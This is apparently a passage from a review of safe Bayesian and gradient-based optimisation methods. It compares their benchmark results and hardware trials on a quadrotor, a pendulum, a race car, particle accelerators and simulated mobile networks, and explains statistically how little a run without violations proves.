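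After the switch to the harder task, LB-SGD kept the expected cost within its limit. The main baseline, an augmented Lagrangian method, adjusts a penalty until the constraint holds. It exceeded the limit with all three robots because it had to learn a new penalty. Its final task performance was slightly better than LB-SGD's, which Usmanova and colleagues attribute to LB-SGD's limited exploration. Since the baseline also tries to satisfy the constraint, the difference comes from LB-SGD staying safe during training rather than from the limit itself.

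LB-SGD's safety proof does not cover these runs because it assumes unbiased gradients, and these gradients came from a learned model of the environment whose errors can bias them. The tests therefore provide some evidence that the method tolerates a moderately wrong model, but they used only five seeds per robot and limited only the average cost.

### Losses while the system runs

Hutchinson and colleagues compared OSOCO, which shrinks optimistic proposals until they are safe, with SO-PGD, which explores first. The problem had two parameters, one fixed linear constraint, noise of 0.01 and costs that changed every round. Over 30 runs, the faster version of OSOCO had lower regret than SO-PGD and never violated the constraint, which agrees with the proofs. But SO-PGD used the exploration length from its theory, which is 464 rounds in a run of 10,000 regardless of measurement noise. With so little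 noise, a shorter exploration phase might have narrowed the gap in regret.

A third method, DPP, allows violations and had the lowest regret, but it exceeded the limit by a sizeable amount. When Hutchinson and colleagues tuned it to keep violations very small, its regret became substantial. DPP is also designed for richer feedback that includes the slope of the constraint.

In this set-up, the cost is 3‖x − v‖², where each coordinate of the target v averages −0.5, and the limit is −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.8. Without the limit, the best fixed setting is (−0.5, −0.5), which exceeds the limit by 0.2. The best safe setting is (−0.4, −0.4), and its average cost is 0.06 higher per round. Over 10,000 rounds, an operator who ignored the limit would lower the total cost by about 600, which would count as negative regret.

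### Why the results do not form a ranking

| Method tested | Parameters | Noise | Runs | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 2 | not given with the results | 10,000 | best setting so far |
| ISE-BO, random functions | 2 | not given with the results | 50 | best setting so far |
| GoOSE, random functions | 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 40 or 10 | loss on individual trials |
| LB-SGD, quadratic | 2 to 4 | 0.001 | 10 | current setting (best so far for its rivals) |
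| OSOCO | 2 | 0.01 | 30 | total loss over the run |

These differences are large enough to change which method looks best. A method that spends 50 trials exploring and then finds an excellent setting does well if it is scored on the best setting found so far, but badly if every trial counts towards the score. Functions that vary quickly also need more trials than smooth ones, whatever the method.

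The papers run even their common baseline, SafeOpt, in different ways, so "twice as fast as SafeOpt" could mean something different in each. Sui and colleagues ran it with a Lipschitz constant estimated from sampled functions. Turchetta and colleagues dropped the constant and set the multiplier to 3. Bottero and colleagues used the constant to choose trials but not to certify them.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. If two methods are equally good, a method chosen in advance will still win on at least eight of ten functions about 5 per cent of the time. An average over ten functions can reveal a large difference but not a small one.

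Stenger and colleagues describe the lack of standard benchmark problems for control as a significant gap. They offer guidance on choosing baselines, measures and statistical tests, along with TuneControl, a small, extensible collection of controller-tuning problems that they call a step towards a benchmark suite. Shared problems would remove one source of disagreement, but papers on safe methods would also need to use the same seed set, noise level and multiplier, and count violations in the same way. If they also reported numerical results for a search that ignores safety, readers could compare how much performance safe methods give up across papers.

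## Trials on physical equipment and live facilities

On real equipment nobody knows the true constraint function, so the evidence about safety consists of sensor records and any damage. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware papers, all from 2025 or earlier, which give a broad picture of such trials.

### What the 110 papers cover

More than half of the papers, 57, used the basic method with no extension of any kind. Another 16 used safe exploration, and 10 handled unknown constraints without requiring every trial to be safe. The vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters. Combining the review's list of applications with its list of methods shows where the safe trials took place. (A few papers appear under two headings.)

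| Area | Papers | With safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and other locomotion | 28 | 2 |
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Robotic manipulation | 17 | 1 |
| Medical | 17 | 0 |
| Industry and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Automotive | 5 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

Three of the 16 are papers by König and colleagues on rotary and precision motion systems, one of them for the semiconductor industry. The six demonstrators are machines such as quadrotors and pendulums. According to Stenger and colleagues, researchers mainly use these to show that a new method works on hardware in principle. None of the medical papers used safe exploration, although one on a prosthetic knee handled unknown constraints.

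Stenger and colleagues searched 22 journals and conferences in control and robotics for papers with "Bayesian optimization" in the title or abstract. They then added hardware papers from elsewhere, without claiming to have found them all. The search therefore favours control, robotics and Bayesian optimisation. It would miss a paper on a gradient method such as LB-SGD unless the title or abstract also mentioned Bayesian optimisation. Most of the physics and medicine papers come from the additions.

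The counts also provide little evidence about safety. Experiments in some of the 57 papers may not have needed a safe method because the search range contained no dangerous settings, or because engineers had removed them by hand. The 16 papers show that researchers ran safe methods on hardware, but counting them does not show how many trials broke a limit. Researchers whose trial wrecked the equipment may never have published it, and companies that tune their own machines have little reason to publish.

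### A quadrotor and a pendulum

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. The researchers tuned two gains that set how strongly a small commercial quadrotor reacts to its distance from a target and to its own speed. In each trial, the quadrotor had five seconds to move one metre. They scored each trial on a combination of position error, speed, tilt and control effort.

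The safety limit applied to this score, so no controller was allowed to perform much worse than the initial one. Unstable controllers usually score far worse, so the limit excluded crashes indirectly. It had to lie slightly below the initial controller's score to give the seed some margin. (The printed formula puts the limit slightly above that score, which is probably a slip.)

The search started from gains of (−0.4, −0.4), which flew poorly but stably, and could choose among 10,000 combinations, including some that Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately added because they were certain to crash the quadrotor. In 30 trials, or two and a half minutes of measured flight, their modified SafeOpt found a controller with a fast, smooth response and never tried one below the limit. The paper shows the improvement as flight paths but does not quantify it. No comparison flight was made with an ordinary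 search, but Berkenkamp and colleagues note that such a search would have begun with gains of (0.1, 0.1), which are unstable.

*GoSafe* compares its algorithm with SafeOpt on a rotary pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole upright. The search tuned two controller gains, and both the arm and the pole had to stay within 90 degrees of their central positions. GoSafe ran 20 trials near the safe starting gains, then another 100 to learn which states a backup controller could rescue the pole from. It then searched for other safe regions, though most of these trials ended early because the backup controller took over. GoSafe found a second safe region, with a slightly better controller than SafeOpt could reach, and the pole never fell in any of several complete runs.

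A baseline that tolerates failures found a similarly good controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. The safe method needed more than 120 trials, which gives a rough hardware measurement of how much safety slows the search. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the experimenters gave the baseline a length scale ten times as long to make it explore faster. This probably also added to its failures.

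### A race car with the wrong starting assumptions

Another of the 16 papers is about a full-size autonomous race car. Its engineers tuned a single factor that scales the acceleration limits in the planning software. A higher factor gives faster laps. Each lap was one trial, with limits on wheel slip, understeer and distance from the planned path.

In a 14-lap run on a Spanish circuit, the safe search ended with a factor of 0.83, which left the car slower than the 0.9 reached by manual tuning. Some laps also exceeded the search's 10 per cent limit on wheel slip.

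The engineers attributed these violations to a mismatch between the model's starting assumptions and the real car. Manual driving had convinced them that factors below 1.0 were not critical. They therefore gave the model a starting curve for each constraint that reached the limit exactly at 1.0. For the distance from the planned path, the limit was 0.7 metres and the curve was

0.7 · e^(5.5(θ − 1)),

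where θ is the factor. The standard deviation around this curve was 0.1 metres. With bounds of three standard deviations, the model certified every factor up to about 0.90 before the car had completed a lap. (The curves for wheel slip and understeer allowed slightly more.) On the track, wheel slip stopped the search at 0.83. In effect, the engineers had given the search a large seed set, and part of it was unsafe.

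No harm followed. The safety driver noticed no instability, the data showed none, and the engineers concluded that the limit on wheel slip was too strict for this car. But the same error in a limit that was necessary for safety could have put the car off the track.

### Particle accelerators

A particle accelerator resembles the reactor of the earlier examples more closely than a robot does. It is an expensive facility with many limits, and its operators want to improve it while it runs. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tested safe search at the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator in Switzerland. (The review's list does not include this paper, which shows what its search can miss.)

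Protons that stray from the beam can damage the machine, so operators adjust magnets to reduce these losses. If certain signals pass their limits, an interlock cuts the beam, and restarting takes time. Kirschner and colleagues used 224 such signals as constraints, mostly currents, temperatures and loss readings. They put them all on one scale with

g(x) = (signal − limit)/limit,

so any signal at three quarters of its limit gives g = −0.25.

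The comparison included several versions of LineBO, which differ in how they choose the line to search. One estimates the direction of steepest improvement, while another adjusts one magnet at a time. Both also have a variant that limits each step to a tenth of the allowed range. Three other methods ignored the safety limits: CMA-ES, an evolutionary search; Nelder-Mead, a classic search without gradients; and LineBO with its safety rule switched off.

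| | Low beam current | Full production current |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets tuned | 5 | 16 |
| Starting point | deliberately worsened | normal settings |
| Safe, estimated direction | no interruption | no interruption in two runs |
| Safe, one magnet at a time | no interruption | interruption, run ended after 110 steps |
| CMA-ES | no interruption, but over a warning limit | interruption, run ended after 50 steps |
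| Nelder-Mead | interruption at step 12 | – |
| LineBO without safety | interruption at step 19 | – |

At low current, the safe versions and CMA-ES all reduced the losses to about the same level, and a safe version with limited steps reached it fastest. At full current there was less room for improvement because the machine started close to its best settings. Kirschner and colleagues report that the step-limited search along estimated directions matched or beat both CMA-ES and the level human operators achieve.

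Two things could explain why a safe search was interrupted at full current. The full-current runs used an earlier set-up with no safety margin, so noise in a signal close to its limit could have tripped the interlock. That set-up also combined all 224 signals into one constraint by taking the highest value of g at each setting, which can hide a signal that is rising fast. Suppose the operator raises a magnet's current in equal steps and two signals behave as follows.

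| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g for signal A | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| g for signal B | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Highest | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The highest value is flat up to step 2, so a model of it would not predict trouble at step 3. A separate model of signal B would show a rise of 0.3 at every step. For the low-current results in the table, Kirschner and colleagues modelled the signals separately and kept a margin of 10 per cent. Their more cautious set-up therefore has a clean record only at low current, where the losses are smaller and the limits further away.

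Small steps also saved time. The accelerator's feedback systems have to settle after each change before a reading is useful, and they take longer after a large change. A version without a step limit took about 1.5 times as long to complete its search. Most of the theory treats all trials as equally long, so it doesn't account for this advantage.

The same institute runs SwissFEL, a free-electron laser that produces short X-ray pulses. The review's 16 papers include Kirschner and colleagues' 2019 work on this laser, and the group had previously found that LineBO tuned the pulse intensity better than Nelder-Mead. In the 2022 trial, they adjusted target values for the beam's position (10 according to the text, 24 according to a caption) and combined 16 loss monitors into one constraint. CMA-ES and two versions of LineBO all reached a similar intensity without causing any losses. CMA-ES ignores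 the limits and did no worse, so this trial is no evidence that the precautions worked. Small steps did have a practical benefit, because the pulse intensity dropped less often during the search, which matters when operators tune the laser while other scientists are using it.

### Spinal stimulation and mobile networks

Sui and colleagues discuss stimulating patients with spinal cord injuries, but they tested SafeOpt only on recorded rat data, so no patient or animal received a stimulus that it had chosen. They fitted the kernel to experimental data from 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. A clinician with a new patient would not have such data, so the test is more informative about the search than about choosing the model, which is harder. The group later used StageOpt, its two-stage method, in clinical experiments on spinal cord stimulation.

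The other application is mobile networks. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, adjust either an antenna's tilt or its beam width while keeping enough users above a minimum signal strength. All their results come from a simulator. They built 15 networks from five city maps with three traffic levels each, and started the search from ten different safe settings.

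The CoSBO algorithm begins with ten data points from the most similar antenna elsewhere in the network and then runs SafeOpt-MC. It found the best tilt about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt-MC alone. On a live network, where measuring the effect of one setting often takes a day, that would save about a week. The gain was slight for beam width. A random search that ignored the coverage limit was faster than both.

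Parts of this set-up would be hard to reproduce on a live network. Castell Blasco and Bouton rescaled every function using its true minimum and maximum, which they knew only because the simulator could compute them. They suggest estimating these values from similar antennas or past network data. In one example, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions, so the search could enter a region where nobody had tested this antenna. CoSBO treats borrowed data as less certain than data from the antenna being tuned, but misleading data from another antenna could still make an unsafe setting look safe. The main comparison measures how quickly each method finds good settings, not how often it breaks the coverage limit.

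### What operators added to the algorithm

In all the hardware trials, people protected the equipment in ways that are not part of the algorithm's proof. At the proton accelerator, the search could change each magnet's current by at most 2 amperes either way, a range that operators typically use. System experts helped choose the ranges so that a change of less than about a tenth of the range would not suddenly drive a signal to its limit. This is the smoothness assumption again, which the experts helped satisfy by restricting the search to a region where they expected it to hold.

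Experts also checked the model. Kirschner and colleagues recommend plotting the predicted safe settings after the first safe reading and asking someone who knows the machine whether the plot is believable. If the safe region looks too large, the operator shortens the length scale. The team also made similar plots during the search and found them extremely valuable. This check supplies some of the knowledge that a norm bound provides in the proofs, but the expert does not have to put a number on it.

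Kirschner and colleagues kept the model's settings fixed during a run, with a length scale of a fifth of each magnet's range. A method that keeps re-estimating its length scale may overestimate it early on, when all the readings come from a flat stretch near the seed, and then take too long a step. Fixed settings prevent this, but they also prevent the model from correcting a length scale that was too long from the start.

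Most of the teams gave the algorithm a stricter limit than the real one. The accelerator team used each signal's warning level, where there was one, rather than the level that cuts the beam. The race car's engineers tightened each limit to allow for variation from lap to lap. GoSafe's backup controller took over when the guaranteed distance to the limit fell below 1. If that distance is in radians, like the limits, the controller took over with up to 57 of the 90 degrees remaining.

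Finally, independent safeguards limited the harm a mistake could do. The accelerator had its interlock, and the team first ran the search at about a twentieth of the production current. The race car had a stability controller and a safety driver. On the quadrotor, separate controllers handled the heading and the other two directions of movement, so a bad pair of gains could directly affect only one direction.

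A clean safety record depends on the whole setup, including its protective systems, so an operator who copies only the algorithm cannot expect the same record. The protective systems can also hide how bad a violation was. When the interlock cuts the beam, the accelerator records no reading for that setting, so nobody knows how far the signal would have gone past its limit.

### How little a clean run proves

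Suppose every trial has the same chance p of a violation, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that n clean trials leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

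| Clean trials in a row | Highest plausible violation rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | useless |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 109 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The quadrotor's 30 trials without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of nearly one in ten. At that rate, 95 per cent of sets of 30 trials would contain at least one violation.

A long run without failures may only mean that the search has not yet reached a dangerous setting. On the accelerator at full current, the safe search that adjusted one magnet at a time completed 109 steps without an interruption, then tripped the interlock on the next. CMA-ES, which ignores the limits, managed 49 steps, more than the whole quadrotor run. Comparison with an unprotected search on the same machine is more informative, so the baseline's 10 and 7 failures are better evidence for GoSafe's precautions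 than the clean runs alone.

Even the figure of 3/n is too optimistic for trials within one run, because they are not independent. They share a kernel, a length scale and a seed set, so an error in any of these affects the whole run. Many trials are also easy, such as those close to the seed or repeated near the best setting. It is safer to count whole runs. On that basis, the two clean full-current runs at the accelerator are compatible with an interruption in up to 78 per cent of runs. Adding the interrupted run of the other safe version gives one failure in three, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 per cent.

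Pooling results from different papers is of limited help. If each of the review's 16 papers on safe exploration had reported exactly one clean run, the violation rate could still plausibly be as high as 17 per cent, and the race car results show that not all the runs were clean. The pooled figure would also combine quadrotors, motors and lasers, so it would not be the violation rate of any particular machine.

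An operator can lower the bound only by collecting more clean trials on the same machine, which can take hours or years depending on the machine. At five seconds of flight per trial, 3,000 quadrotor trials would take a little over four hours, not counting battery changes. For an antenna that yields one reading a day, 300 trials would take ten months, and 3,000 would take more than eight years.
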